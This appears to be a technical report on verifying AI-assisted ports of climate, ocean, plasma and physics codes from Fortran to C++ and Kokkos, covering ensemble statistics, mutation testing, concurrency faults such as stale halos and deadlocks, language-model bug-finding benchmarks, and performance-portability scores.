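
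A z-score expresses how far a new run lies from the Fortran average, in units of that spread:

z = (x − m) / s

Here x is the quantity in the new run, and m and s are its mean and standard deviation in the Fortran runs. In an invented example, five Fortran runs give average rainfall of 2.88, 2.89, 2.90, 2.91 and 2.92 millimetres a day. Their mean is 2.90. The squared deviations add up to 0.0010, and dividing by 4 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.0158. A Kokkos run with 2.93 millimetres scores 0.03 / 0.0158 = 1.9, and a run with 2.94 scores 2.5.

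With 59 quantities and 100 runs, each version had 5,900 scores. The team scored each Fortran run against the other 99, so that its own values did not affect the mean and standard deviation used to score it. In both versions, 95.3 percent of the scores lay within two standard deviations of the mean. If the quantities follow a bell curve, chance alone would give about 95.4 percent.

The match is encouraging, but the pooled percentage is not a sensitive test. If a fault shifted one of the 59 quantities by one standard deviation, about 16 of its 100 scores would fall outside the limits instead of 5, but the overall figure would drop only from 95.3 to 95.1 percent. Ren and colleagues also plotted each quantity separately and found that the two versions overlapped substantially, but two bell curves one standard deviation apart also overlap substantially. Comparing the two versions' averages for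 each quantity would be much more revealing. With 100 runs of each version, chance typically moves the difference between the averages by only about 0.14 standard deviations, so a shift of one standard deviation would be obvious.

Ten days is also too short to reveal some faults. FESOM2 ran normally for about 110 days with the wrong constant. NICAM includes soil, sea ice and an upper ocean, which all change slowly, so a mistake in one of them might hardly affect the weather in the first ten days. The ensembles are evidence only about the quantities the team measured, over the period it simulated.

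### Ensembles as a routine test

Climate modellers developed ensemble tests to replace a much more laborious comparison. CESM is an American climate model with over 2.5 million lines of code. When its developers made a change that altered the last digits of the results, they used to run the old and new versions for about 400 simulated years each, and climate scientists then studied the output. Price-Broncucia and colleagues describe the ensemble test that replaced this method, which at first used one-year runs. A later version, introduced in *Nine time steps*, needs only four and a half simulated hours.

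The developers create a large ensemble once with the accepted version, then make just three new runs to test each change. The CESM test checks combinations of quantities that normally vary together. For example, heavy rain and a clear sky are each plausible, but not at the same time. NICAM's simpler test, which scores one quantity at a time, could miss such a combination. The CESM test fails a new version if at least three combinations lie outside their normal range in at least two of the three runs. The developers set the width of that range so that the accepted version rarely fails, since people soon ignore a test that raises false alarms.

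Short runs make even a small change stand out, because the tiny starting differences have had little time to grow and the normal spread is still narrow. But a slow fault has no time to develop in them, so a team that worries about both kinds of fault needs short and long runs.

The test also averages each quantity over the whole globe. This has worked well for the atmosphere, but in an earlier study of an ocean model it hid real changes. If a fault warms one ocean and cools another by the same amount, the global average does not change. Someone who knows the system has to decide which regions and depths to examine separately.

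An ensemble test checks whether two versions are distinguishable, and *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* (2025) stresses that this is different from checking whether the new one is correct. If a team adds a new physical process, the results ought to change, so the test is of little use. Even when a failure is unexpected, the new version may be the better one.

Finding the cause of a failure is harder still. *Making root cause analysis feasible for large code bases* (2018) describes one investigation in CESM that depended as much on knowledge of climate science, experience with the code and intuition as on data analysis. The paper proposes tools to narrow the search by mapping the dependencies among about 660,000 lines of the model's code.

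Some checks need no reference version, so they can reveal faults that an old program and its translation share. *Property Testing for Ocean Models* mentions two. Developers can label every term in the code with its physical units and check that the units agree, which would expose a speed added to a temperature. They can also rotate the simulated ocean by 90 degrees and check that the solution rotates with it. A routine that swaps east and north would probably fail this test.

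### Testing the test

A comparison can succeed because the new code is right or because the test never used it. Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering*, separate the two cases by breaking the code on purpose. They had agents translate parts of MCFM, a Fortran program that predicts the results of particle collisions, into C++. A translated file had to pass two checks:

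1. The team's tools deliberately alter the file and run a benchmark calculation. The result must change.
2. They run the benchmark with the unaltered file. The result must match the Fortran's to within a fixed tolerance.

Files that no benchmark uses get the label "translated" but not "verified".

One alteration per file is not enough to show which branches a test reaches. If a file has ten branches, altering the one that the benchmark uses doesn't show whether the test reaches the other nine. For example, the CReSS kernel lacked a branch that was in the original. If somebody had altered that branch in the original and rerun the test on the saved data, the unchanged output would have shown that the test did not reach it. A reviewer can therefore ask for one alteration in each branch that matters.

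FESOM2's developers also got misleading matches when they created a field and passed it between processes before porting the code that calculates it. The field contained only zeros, but it matched the previous stage of the port exactly because it had been empty there too. The mistake surfaced only when later code used the field. A simple check that each value lies within its physical range can catch this much earlier, for example by flagging an air temperature of zero kelvin.

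MCFM contains an example that a benchmark could not settle at all. A short Fortran file gives names to four levels of numerical precision, and more than 200 other files use them. One line defines `dp`, or double precision, as a kind of number with at least 15 significant digits:

```fortran
integer, parameter :: dp = selected_real_kind(15)
```

In Fortran, the name `dp` stands for an integer code that the compiler uses to select a type of number. C++ has no equivalent, so the translator must decide what the name should mean. Dhruv and colleagues repeated the translation many times with different models, and the runs gave two incompatible answers:

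```cpp
typedef double dp;   // a type of number
const int dp = 8;    // just the integer 8
```

Two of three runs with Claude Opus 5 produced real types. The third, and all three runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, produced plain integers. Most of these integers were the size of each type in bytes, but one run copied the number of digits, which made `dp` equal to 15. Every version passed every test because the rest of the translated code used `double` directly and never used `dp`.

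The integer version is harmless while nobody uses it. If a programmer later writes `dp x = 0.1;`, the compiler will reject the line, so the error won't be hidden. The danger is code that depends on the value, for instance by checking whether `dp` is 8 to set the precision of a calculation. That code would work with one agent's file but silently use the wrong precision with another's.

Changing the 8 in the file to a 9 would have revealed that the benchmark did not test this difference. If the result stays the same after the change, the benchmark cannot show which translation is right. The experts' instructions to the agents did not specify the right translation either. In one other run, an agent using Claude Code noticed the problem and flagged the file for a person to decide.

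## Checking concurrent code

When a new version of a concurrent program gives the same results as the old one, the comparison covers only the orders in which threads and processes happened to run. Another run with the same code and inputs can use a different order and give a wrong answer, so even a thousand matching runs may be weak evidence that the new version is correct.

### A lost update, step by step

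In the earlier example, two threads each added one to a counter that stood at 7. Adding one takes the processor three steps: load the value from memory, add one and store the result. Two threads take six steps between them, and each thread's own steps stay in order. An ordering is therefore a choice of which three of the six places go to thread A, which gives 6! / (3! × 3!) = 20 orderings. Here are two of them:

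| Step | An ordering that works | An ordering that loses an update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A loads 7 | A loads 7 |
| 2 | A adds one and has 8 | B loads 7 |
| 3 | A stores 8 | A adds one and has 8 |
| 4 | B loads 8 | B adds one and has 8 |
| 5 | B adds one and has 9 | A stores 8 |
| 6 | B stores 9 | B stores 8 |

The counter ends at 9 only if one thread stores its result before the other loads the value. Each thread loads first and stores last, so one thread has to finish before the other starts. Only 2 of the 20 orderings meet that condition, and the other 18 leave the counter at 8.

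The program may fail in far fewer than 90 percent of runs, because the orderings are not equally likely. The three steps take a few billionths of a second, and the threads may rarely reach the counter that close together. Suppose they clash in one run out of 10,000. The chance that 1,000 test runs all miss the clash is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 percent. A tester would need about 30,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once. The fault can be more likely to appear in real use. If the clash occurs in one of every 10,000 time steps of an ocean model, a simulated year of 17,280 steps has an 82 percent chance of containing at least one.

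These figures also assume that the runs are independent. Repeated runs on the same quiet machine tend to have similar timings, so a fault can be much rarer in testing than in use. This happened with the Therac-25, where a fault appeared only when the operator typed quickly enough.

Programmers can prevent the lost update with a lock that a thread holds through all three steps, or with an atomic addition, which the hardware performs as one indivisible step. The FESOM2 port uses atomic additions where many edges of the mesh contribute to the same point. This prevents lost contributions, but the order of the additions still varies, so the rounding varies too.

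A lock in the wrong place can prevent a data race without preventing errors. If each thread locks the counter to load it, releases the lock, and locks it again to store the result, the two threads never touch the counter at the same moment, so there is no data race, but all 18 bad orderings are still possible. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Approach for Fixing Concurrency Bugs via SHB-Based Context Extractor*, call this an atomicity violation. They also describe order violations, in which two accesses happen in the wrong order although a lock protects both, such as when one thread reads a field before another has filled it.

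### Deadlocks

Locks can cause deadlock. Suppose one part of an ocean model locks the temperature array and then the salinity array, while another part locks them in the opposite order. If thread A takes the temperature lock and thread B takes the salinity lock, each then waits for the other to release its lock, and neither ever continues. Programmers avoid this by having every thread take the locks in the same order.

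A thread can also wait forever for a signal that never comes, which Li and colleagues call a communication deadlock. Similar deadlocks occur between processes that exchange messages through MPI, the standard message-passing library in scientific computing. Each MPI message carries a numeric tag, and a receiver waiting for a message with tag 2 will wait forever if the sender gave it tag 1.

### Stale halos

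Unlike threads, processes do not share memory. When a large model divides its grid among processes, each process owns some of the points. To update the points at the edge of its share, it needs values from neighbouring processes, so it keeps copies of them, called a halo, and refreshes the copies by exchanging messages. If the program omits a refresh, the process calculates with stale values.

For example, two processes might update a row of six temperatures. The two end points stay fixed, and at each step each point between them becomes the average of its two neighbours. Process A owns points 1 to 3 and keeps a copy of point 4. Process B owns points 4 to 6 and keeps a copy of point 3.

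| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | Point 5 | Point 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| After step 1 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| After step 2, with fresh halos | 10 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 20 |
| After step 2, with stale halos | 10 | 12.5 | 15 | 15 | 17.5 | 20 |

In the last row, A still uses 20 for point 4 and B still uses 10 for point 3. The result looks at least as plausible as the correct one. Changing the number of processes can reveal the error. With one process there is no halo and the error disappears, and with three it moves to other points. Repeating the run unchanged does not reveal it, because the same division of the grid gives the same wrong numbers every time.

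Stale halos caused some of the hardest bugs in the FESOM2 port. Many loops in the Fortran calculate values at a process's own points and also at its halo points, so that the program can skip a later exchange. The limits of such a loop look unusual, and in some places the port covered only the owned points. Koldunov and colleagues trace the worst case through five steps:

1. One routine calculated two coefficients, which control exchange between the air and the sea, at owned points only.
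2. The sea-ice code read those coefficients at halo points, where they were out of date.
3. The state of the ice then differed slightly from one process to another.
4. Neighbouring processes both calculate the wind's drag on the mesh cells along their shared boundary, and their answers no longer agreed.
5. The sea-surface calculation relies on terms from the two sides cancelling. They no longer cancelled, so the model did not conserve water.

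The resulting instability grows with the square of the time step, so it was about 13 times as strong at 1,800 seconds as at 500. The model withstood it at the shorter step but diverged at the longer one, without any error message. Such faults appeared only at some process counts.

The team found the cause with a probe that copies a field, refreshes the copy's halo, and compares the copy with the original. Any halo point that differs was stale. They ran the probe on every suspect field at once and found stale halos in the two coefficients. The probe needs no reference program, but somebody has to decide which fields to test and when their halos should be fresh.

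In a related fault, one module reserved memory only for owned points, and another read halo points from the same array, so it got whatever values were already in memory. A sea-ice run crashed at its second step, but only when it used several processes, and a range check reported an ice thickness of seven million metres.

FESOM2 cannot give identical output at every process count, although Koldunov and colleagues suggest in one passage that the whole model should. Besides the summation order mentioned earlier, the way it fills in missing values near coasts depends on how the mesh is divided. These differences exist in the original Fortran. A reviewer comparing runs at different process counts therefore needs a tolerance and the help of someone who knows which coastal points may legitimately differ.

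A single process can also have stale copies if it uses a GPU. FESOM2's out-of-date water velocity, described earlier, was one example. The team initially suspected four fields. Turning off the copying of each field in turn gave misleading results, because it also changed the timing on the GPU and therefore the order of additions, which was enough to alter a chaotic simulation. So they left all the copying on and afterwards overwrote the CPU's copy of each field with "not a number", a value that spreads through any calculation that uses it. The run failed at once when they overwrote the velocity, but overwriting the other three fields changed nothing.

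### ORB5X's four gates

The plasma code ORB5X has both messages and GPU threads. As outlined earlier, Sadr and colleagues added these one at a time, and a change had to agree with the Fortran at each gate before it moved to the next:

| Gate | What is new | Faults that first become visible |
|---|---|---|
| One process on an ordinary processor | Only the calculation | Wrong array positions, loop limits or order of updates |
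| Several processes on ordinary processors | Messages | Missing halo refreshes, wrong totals across processes, particles lost in transfer, faults in jointly written files |
| One GPU | Many threads and a separate memory | Missing copies between memories, data races in kernels |
| Several GPUs | Messages and GPU threads together | Faults that need both, such as sending data before a kernel has finished writing it |

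If a test passes on one process and fails on four, the reviewer can start with the messages between processes instead of the plasma physics. *LLM-HPC++* (Diehl, Nader and Gupta, 2025) reports a failure of this kind. The researchers asked language models for parallel programs that draw the Mandelbrot set, an easy task because each pixel is independent. LLaMA's MPI program worked on one process but crashed on several. After they fixed that crash, the program crashed again while gathering the results. GPT-5's programs ran without faults.

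ORB5X also kept the original's rules about which process owns what. The simulation divides a doughnut-shaped plasma into slices, and it can make several clones of the grid, each with a share of the particles. Each process owns the particles in one slice of one clone, so four slices and three clones need 12 processes. Particles can cross several slices in one time step, so the code counts those that have left, exchanges the counts, sends the particles and fills the gaps. Because Sadr and colleagues kept this arrangement, they could look in the kernels for the cause of a difference in results without also having to check a new division of the work.

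The gates still consist of ordinary runs, so a GPU kernel with a race that shows up once in 10,000 runs would probably pass the last two.

### Trying the orderings on purpose

A model checker deliberately explores different orderings of the threads' steps. Java Pathfinder, for example, runs a Java program until more than one thread could take the next step. It saves the program's state, lets one thread go first and follows what happens. Then it returns to the saved state and tries another thread. This way it can find a lost update, however unlikely the timing that causes it is in practice.

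Concurrent code is hard to check because its steps can run in so many different orders. Two threads with three steps each have 20 possible orderings. With ten steps each they have 184,756, and with 20 steps each about 138 billion. Four threads with ten steps each have roughly 5 × 10²¹. Checkers save work by recognising states they have already explored and skipping orderings that cannot affect the result, but the number still grows too fast for them to check a whole ocean model or a GPU program with thousands of threads.

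*CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) used Java Pathfinder to test how well language models write concurrent code. It used 115 problems, of which 43 came from a textbook and 72 were rewritten versions of those. To keep the checking feasible, the problems limited the number of threads and repetitions. The checker also had a time limit and a depth limit of ten times the depth the reference solution required. A program passed if it compiled and the checker found no fault. Programs that ran on a single thread failed because they avoided the task of writing concurrent code.

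The study, published in March 2026, covered 23 models. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | Passed at first attempt | At least one pass in three attempts | Did not compile | Deadlocks | Data races | Uncaught exceptions | Checker stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.4% | 91.3% | 2 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.8% | 79.1% | 1 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.1% | 73.9% | 0 | 6 | 5 | 14 | 3 |
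| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 82.6% | 11 | 1 | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.6% | 61.7% | 41 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 1 |

The fault counts cover first attempts and are only a rough guide, because they do not always match the number of failed problems. Gemini 3 Pro failed 39 problems, but its listed faults total 28. The counts still show that weaker models often wrote code that would not compile, while most of the strongest models' mistakes were in code that compiled. All these models are now old, so their pass rates are weak evidence about current models.

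The ranking is also less certain than it looks, because Huang and colleagues counted a program as wrong if the checker crashed or ran out of resources, even though the program might have been correct. If all such programs were correct, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 would tie at 93 of 115.

To test how reliable a pass was, two of the researchers examined 115 of the 829 programs that had passed. They judged 106 to be correct, a precision of 92 percent. Of the other nine, four sent wrong values between threads and two had threads that never interacted. In one program, each thread created its own copy of an object they were supposed to share, so the program cannot have a data race but doesn't do what it was meant to do. The researchers found such failures by comparing each program with what the problem asked for, which a checker cannot do unless somebody writes the requirement into the code as an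 assertion.

Comparing a program's text with a correct solution was a poor substitute for checking the program. CodeBLEU scores the similarity of two programs from 0 to 1, based on their wording, structure and data flow. The small model Zephyr 7B averaged 0.53 and WizardCoder 33B averaged 0.46, yet Zephyr solved 4 problems at the first attempt and WizardCoder solved 48. Removing `synchronized`, the keyword that makes a Java method take a lock, hardly changes the text but can make a correct program faulty.

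The limits on threads and repetitions also affect which faults a check can find. Huang and colleagues argue that for a shared counter, more of either would reveal no new kind of behaviour. That is reasonable for a lost update, but a check limited to a few repetitions would miss a fault like the one in the Therac-25, where a one-byte variable rolled over on every 256th pass.

A mathematical proof can cover cases that no checker could enumerate. *LARK* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to help prove GPU kernels correct. The system verified nine of ten kernels adapted from widely used AI software and rejected the tenth for a data race, in which one thread read a cell while another was writing to it. The kernel discarded the value it read, so no test of the output could reveal the race, and it does no harm unless someone later changes the code to use the value. However, nine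 of the ten kernels differed slightly in meaning from the originals, for instance by treating a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one, and each proof applies only to the adapted version.

Proofs are laborious to write, and agents may be able to do some of that work. In the tasks of *VerusWeave* (2026), agents repair the proofs of concurrent programs but may not change the program or its specification. This restriction prevents an agent from making a proof succeed by weakening the claim, so a reviewer can concentrate on whether the specification is right.

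### Language models as bug finders

Language models can examine code without running it, even when it is unfinished, but some are much better than others at finding data races. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) tested 14 models on single-file programs of under 400 lines, and their success at detecting data races ranged from 37 to 97 percent. Across all types of fault, four models missed more than half of the faulty programs, although every model recognised over 84 percent of the correct ones. The models also missed more faults in longer programs, which suggests they may do worse on scientific codes with tens of thousands of lines.

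Training models on the results of other tools helps a little. ThreadSanitizer watches a running program for data races. In *Learning Reasoning World Models for Parallel Code*, Singh, Guha and colleagues (2026) trained small models to predict its reports from the source code. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 64.3 to 72.8 percent on about 200 test programs. Its predictions also helped other models fix between 2.7 and 9.1 percentage points more races than they did with their own feedback. At that accuracy, the predictions are worth using only when ThreadSanitizer itself cannot run.

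*Improving MPI Error Detection and Repair with Large Language Models* (Piersall, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, could tell which of 241 small MPI programs had a bug. It was right 44 percent of the time. The researchers then gave it nine examples of faulty programs with explanations, and a checklist of steps such as matching message sizes and comparing tags. Accuracy rose to 78 percent, and the share of faulty programs it caught rose from 35 to 98 percent.

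The improvement is smaller than it sounds. About 174 of the 241 programs were faulty, so a tool that labelled every program faulty would have been right 72 percent of the time. With the checklist, the model came close to doing that, and the share of correct programs it labelled correct fell from 69 to 26 percent. At these rates, if a team checked 1,000 programs of which 50 were faulty, the model would flag 49 of the faulty programs and 703 of the correct ones. Reviewers soon stop reading warnings that are nearly always wrong, even though each false alarm does less harm than a missed bug, as Piersall and colleagues argue.

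Four older analysers scored between 33 and 62 percent on the same programs. The comparison is unfair because Piersall and colleagues chose programs whose faults such tools often miss. The published counts are also inconsistent, because they imply that the number of faulty programs differed between tools that all examined the same 241 programs.

### Repairing concurrency faults

Piersall and colleagues also had the model repair 164 programs that it had consistently flagged. They counted a repair as successful if the new program compiled, leaked no memory or other resources, and finished within 15 minutes. By that standard, 125 repairs (76 percent) succeeded. They did not check whether the repaired programs gave the right answers, so a repair that deleted the troublesome messages could have passed. Mismatched message parameters such as tags were the hardest faults to repair, because the model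 had to work out which messages the programmer meant to pair.

Li and colleagues ran a more demanding test. Their system, ConFixAgent, uses Java Pathfinder to find a fault, picks out the code that could be involved and asks GPT-4 for a repair, then repeats the process until the checker finds nothing wrong. They compared it with two repair tools that do not use language models:

| | ConFixAgent | PFIX | HIPPODROME |
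|---|---|---|---|
| Faults other than deadlocks, out of 33 | 29 | 22 | 21 |
| Deadlocks, out of 10 | 4 | Cannot repair them | Cannot repair them |

Two of PFIX's repairs failed because they introduced a deadlock. HIPPODROME tended to add too many locks, using 39 on a sorting program that ConFixAgent repaired with 6. GPT-4's success rate across all the faults rose from 62 percent when it saw the whole program to 76 percent when it saw only the relevant code.

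But PFIX repaired two faults that ConFixAgent did not. In another case, GPT-4's repair wrongly increased the number of threads. ConFixAgent repaired all three deadlocks in which threads waited in a circle for each other's locks, but only one of the seven in which a thread waited for a signal that never came. Taking locks in a consistent order is usually enough to fix the first type, while repairing a missing signal requires working out which thread should have sent it and when.

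The comparison excluded some faults, most of them because Java Pathfinder could not detect them. HIPPODROME had repaired four of these excluded faults, and counting them would raise its total to 25, still below ConFixAgent's 29. Even so, a repair system built around a checker is limited by what the checker can detect. HIPPODROME's repairs also come with a theoretical guarantee of correctness. A language model's repair has no such guarantee, so confidence in it depends on the check that follows.

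### A reviewer's procedure

Before running any tool, the reviewer can list every piece of data that more than one thread or process uses. The list should include which threads or processes may write each piece, which read it and where copies exist. In a translation, most of this information can be found in the original code, and comparing the limits of each loop and the size of each array with the original would have caught FESOM2's halo faults. In new code, someone who knows the method has to decide, for example, whether two processes should both calculate a value on their boundary or one should send it to the other.

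The reviewer then takes each pair of accesses that could clash and looks for what puts them in order, such as a lock, a message, or a barrier (a point that all threads must reach before any can continue). If nobody can name the mechanism, there probably isn't one. Some steps must also be completed as a group. When a particle moves between processes, for instance, the sender has to remove it and the receiver has to add it, so the total number of particles is a useful check. The reviewer should also note the order in which each thread takes locks, and match every message send with a receive that has the same tag and size.

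Tools can then look for mistakes in this analysis, but each leaves something unchecked:

| Tool | What it can find | What a clean result does not rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Race detector, such as ThreadSanitizer | Accesses that nothing puts in order, in the code that ran | Races in code that did not run, updates lost between separately locked steps, stale halos |
| Model checker | Faults under any ordering within its limits | Faults that need more threads or repetitions, wrong values that no assertion forbids |
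| Runs with different process counts | Stale halos, mismatched messages | Faults that are the same at every count, rare timings |
| Halo probe | Out-of-date copies in the fields somebody chose to test | Stale copies in other fields, errors in the values themselves |
| Language model | Suspicious code, including code that cannot run yet | Any type of fault, especially in long programs |

A race detector is usually a better use of time than thousands of repeated runs. It can report a race even if the threads did not clash during that run, because it checks for memory accesses that no synchronization put in order. It only checks code that the test executes, so the test should use a realistic configuration. Tests should be run with one process, with a few small process counts that divide the grid unevenly, and with the count planned for production.

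Breaking the code on purpose, as described earlier, also works for concurrent code. The reviewer can delete one lock or one halo refresh and repeat the checks. If they all still pass, someone has to read that part of the program.

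## Checking speed on different machines

Speed is easier to check than numerical or concurrent correctness, because a reviewer can directly measure how long a time step takes. But each measurement holds only for a particular machine, problem size and number of processors, and it does not show why a program is slow.

### Layout, data movement and tile size

Many scientific programs spend more time waiting for data from memory than calculating. In *LLM-Driven Development of Portable and Performant GPU Codes*, Davis (2026) profiled the main kernels of five small scientific programs and found that memory speed limited performance in all but one.

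The order in which a program stores its numbers therefore matters a great deal. Suppose an ocean model has 48 layers, and memory delivers numbers in blocks of eight neighbours. A core of an ordinary processor usually works down one column of water at a time. A GPU runs its threads in groups that move in step, 32 to a group on NVIDIA hardware. If each thread takes one column, all 32 threads read the top layer at the same moment, then all read the second layer, and so on. The number of blocks each processor needs depends on the layout:

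| What the program stores side by side | One core reads one column | 32 GPU threads read one layer |
|---|---|---|
| The layers of each column | 6 blocks | 32 blocks |
| The points of each layer | 48 blocks | 4 blocks |

The same loop gives the same answers in all four cases, but the wrong layout moves eight times as much data. Caches, which are small fast memories that keep recently used blocks, can reduce the penalty.

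Data can also be in the wrong memory. An NVIDIA A100 can read its own memory at about 1,555 gigabytes a second, while the usual link to the CPU's memory carries roughly 64. A program that keeps copying fields between the two can easily lose all the time it saved by calculating on the GPU.

Speed also depends on the size of the tile, the block of grid points that a team of threads works on together. NVIDIA GPUs run threads in groups of 32 and AMD's data-centre GPUs run them in groups of 64, so a tile of 32 points fills a group on NVIDIA hardware but leaves half of one idle on AMD hardware. A tile that is too large can need more fast memory than the team has.

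### What Kokkos decides and what it leaves open

Kokkos can choose the layout itself. Programmers store their data in Kokkos arrays, called Views, and when they compile, they pick a backend, the part of Kokkos that targets one kind of processor. *Accelerating phase-field simulations on exascale computing systems for faster-than-real-time precipitate aging predictions* (2026) describes a materials simulation in which the same Kokkos calls produce different layouts and execution patterns on different backends.

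Programmers can also make these choices themselves, as Ren and colleagues did for NICAM. This simplified loop, which cools every point by a tenth of a degree, shows the choices involved:

```cpp
View<double**, LayoutLeft> t("t", ng, nk);
parallel_for("cool",
  MDRangePolicy<Rank<2, Iterate::Right, Iterate::Right>>
    ({0, 0}, {nk, ng}, {4, 64}),
  KOKKOS_LAMBDA(int k, int g) { t(g, k) -= 0.1; });
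```

`LayoutLeft` stores neighbouring places `g` side by side. `Iterate::Right` makes the last loop index, also `g`, vary fastest, so neighbouring threads read neighbouring numbers. `{4, 64}` sets the tile to 4 layers by 64 places. If somebody changed `Right` to `Left`, neighbouring threads would read numbers a whole layer apart. The loop would still be correct, so comparing results would not reveal the change.

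Kokkos also leaves the programmer to decide when to move data between memories. Sadr and colleagues consider this the main limit on the portability of their plasma code. The code's particle kernels can run on any supported processor, but some routines still pass data through ordinary memory because the libraries for message passing, Fourier transforms, linear algebra and file output require it to be there.

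Using Kokkos seems to slow programs only modestly. *Performance Portable SU(N) Lattice Gauge Theory Simulation with Kokkos* (2026) compares a particle-physics program in Kokkos with one in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system. On an A100, the Kokkos version reached 81 to 99 percent of the CUDA version's speed, and more than 90 percent at practical problem sizes. On ordinary processors, FESOM2's C version ran within about 2 percent of the Fortran version's speed. FESOM2's Kokkos version was roughly 13 to 18 percent slower than the C version, though the gap nearly vanished on large meshes.

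### A score for a set of machines

Performance portability had no agreed definition until Pennycook, Sewall and Lee (2016), in *A Metric for Performance Portability*, proposed what is now the usual measure. For each machine i in a set H, they calculate an efficiency eᵢ between 0 and 1. The score is the harmonic mean of these efficiencies:

score = |H| / (1/e₁ + 1/e₂ + … )

Here |H| is the number of machines. If the program fails to run correctly on any of them, the score is zero.

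In their invented example, a program has efficiencies of 100, 80, 50 and 20 percent on four machines. Its score is the harmonic mean, 4 / (1 + 1.25 + 2 + 5), or about 43 percent, while the ordinary average would be 62.5 percent. The harmonic mean stays closer to the worst result, so a team cannot hide poor performance on one machine behind good results on the others. Adding a fifth machine that the program does not support reduces the score to zero.

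Efficiency can mean two things. Application efficiency is the best known running time on a machine divided by the program's running time there. Architectural efficiency is the share of the hardware's theoretical peak that the program reaches. On one of the invented machines, the program is the fastest known, so its application efficiency is 100 percent. But it performs only 40 billion operations a second out of a possible 250 billion, so its architectural efficiency is 16 percent. High application efficiency may only mean that nobody has written a good program for that machine.

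Davis calculated scores from application efficiency for five small programs on five supercomputers, three with NVIDIA GPUs and two with AMD GPUs. The Kokkos versions scored between 0.67 and 0.99. A score is hard to interpret without the list of machines used to calculate it. The OpenACC version of CloverLeaf, a fluid simulation, scored zero across all five machines because the compiler for AMD hardware lacked a feature it needed, but it scored 0.98 on the NVIDIA machines alone.

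The measure also does not account for the effort behind a result. *A Performance-Portable SYCL Implementation of CRK-HACC for Exascale* (2023) points out that a program's score is not lowered for having separate code for each machine. Separate versions would add work for a reviewer, because each needs its own review.

Low scores can have simple causes. The Kokkos version of CloverLeaf was slow mainly in one kernel, which combines values from the whole grid to calculate the time step. A profile showed that threads spent much of their time waiting for each other at barriers. Davis compared the versions and found that only the Kokkos one combined the values over two dimensions at once, while the others treated the grid as one long list. Davis changed the Kokkos version by hand to match the others. Its score was about 0.67 before the change, based on the published running times, and 0.81 afterwards.

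### FESOM2 from 16 seconds a step to 1.3

When all of FESOM2 first ran on GPUs, a GPU node took about 3.8 times as long per time step as an ordinary node. The agent's profile of the run showed that the kernels took only about 7 percent of each step, so speeding them up could have shortened a step by no more than that.

Copying whole fields between GPU memory and ordinary memory took roughly three-quarters of the step. At each halo exchange, the program copied a field from the GPU to ordinary memory, exchanged the halo there and copied the field back. A timer around each part of the model could not reveal this because it counted copying and calculation together. The agent needed a timeline that recorded them separately, from a run on the large production mesh, because the small development mesh behaved differently.

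Koldunov and colleagues kept a ledger of the changes and their effects. These timings are for the largest mesh, with 7.4 million surface points, on four GPU nodes:

| State of the program | Seconds per step |
|---|---|
| Whole model on the GPU | 16.27 |
| Three-dimensional halo fields stay on the GPU | 6.12 |
| Salinity, density and vertical velocity stay there too | 3.80 |
| So do the fields for small eddies | 3.46 |
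| GPU also calculates exchange between air and sea | 2.68 |
| Neighbouring threads read neighbouring memory, and two more large fields stay on the GPU | 1.47 |
| Column solver reuses its own storage | 1.27 |

The first four changes let GPUs exchange halos directly and cut the traffic between memories from about 13 to 3 gigabytes per step. Some of them also required moving small calculations to the GPU. For example, salinity could not stay on the GPU while an ordinary processor enforced its minimum value. After these changes, a GPU node was 1.6 times as fast as an ordinary one and calculation had become the limit on speed, so it was now worth restructuring the kernels.

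Three other changes did not help, and the team removed them:

- **Overlapping communication with calculation:** the processes were mostly waiting for slower processes to finish their share of the work, and overlapping could not recover that time.
- **Persistent message requests:** the program set up each message once and reused it, but this saved too little to matter.
- **Fusing kernel launches:** starting several kernels as one also saved too little.

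Removing failed optimisations is good practice, since they would have left complicated code for somebody to review and maintain with no benefit in return.

The step time fell by 14 percent between the last two rows of the ledger, but in a controlled test on the same nodes, the solver change reduced it by only 2 percent. Some of the apparent gain may therefore come from differences between test runs.

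On the high-resolution meshes, a GPU node finally ran between 1.6 and 3.7 times as fast as an ordinary node. The highest figure comes from the largest mesh on the fewest nodes, where each GPU has the most work. On the smallest mesh, with 130,000 surface points, GPU nodes were faster only when the team used one or two of them. The baseline is the Kokkos version on ordinary processors, not the original Fortran. Each GPU node contains four A100s as well as two ordinary processors, and the comparison does not account for the extra energy the GPUs use, which Koldunov and colleagues suggest measuring in future.

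The agent did much of this tuning, and Koldunov and colleagues list it among the things the agent did well. The work suited an agent because speed could be timed and every change had to leave the results on an ordinary processor bit-identical, so no oceanographer had to judge whether a change had altered the physics on that processor.

### A guard that named one manufacturer

Automatic checks on one machine missed a fault that appeared on another. The code that kept fields on the GPU sat behind this line:

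```cpp
#ifdef KOKKOS_ENABLE_CUDA
```

The line makes the compiler include the code only when Kokkos targets NVIDIA hardware. When the team built the model for LUMI, a supercomputer with AMD MI250X GPUs, the compiler skipped the code without a warning, so the model went back to moving every halo through ordinary memory. Its results were correct, but each step on the largest mesh took 8.7 seconds.

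The team replaced the condition in about ten places with one that covers both manufacturers:

```cpp
#if defined(KOKKOS_ENABLE_CUDA) || defined(KOKKOS_ENABLE_HIP)
```

HIP is AMD's equivalent of CUDA. The repair took less than a day, changed no arithmetic and cut the step to 3.4 seconds.

Taking the repaired build as the best known, the faulty build's efficiency on AMD was 3.4 / 8.7 = 0.39. If its efficiency on NVIDIA hardware was 1, its score for the two machines was

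2 / (1/1 + 1/0.39) ≈ 0.56

The repaired build scores 1 only because it is the best known version on both machines. A faster version on AMD hardware would lower the build's score even if the build itself stayed the same.

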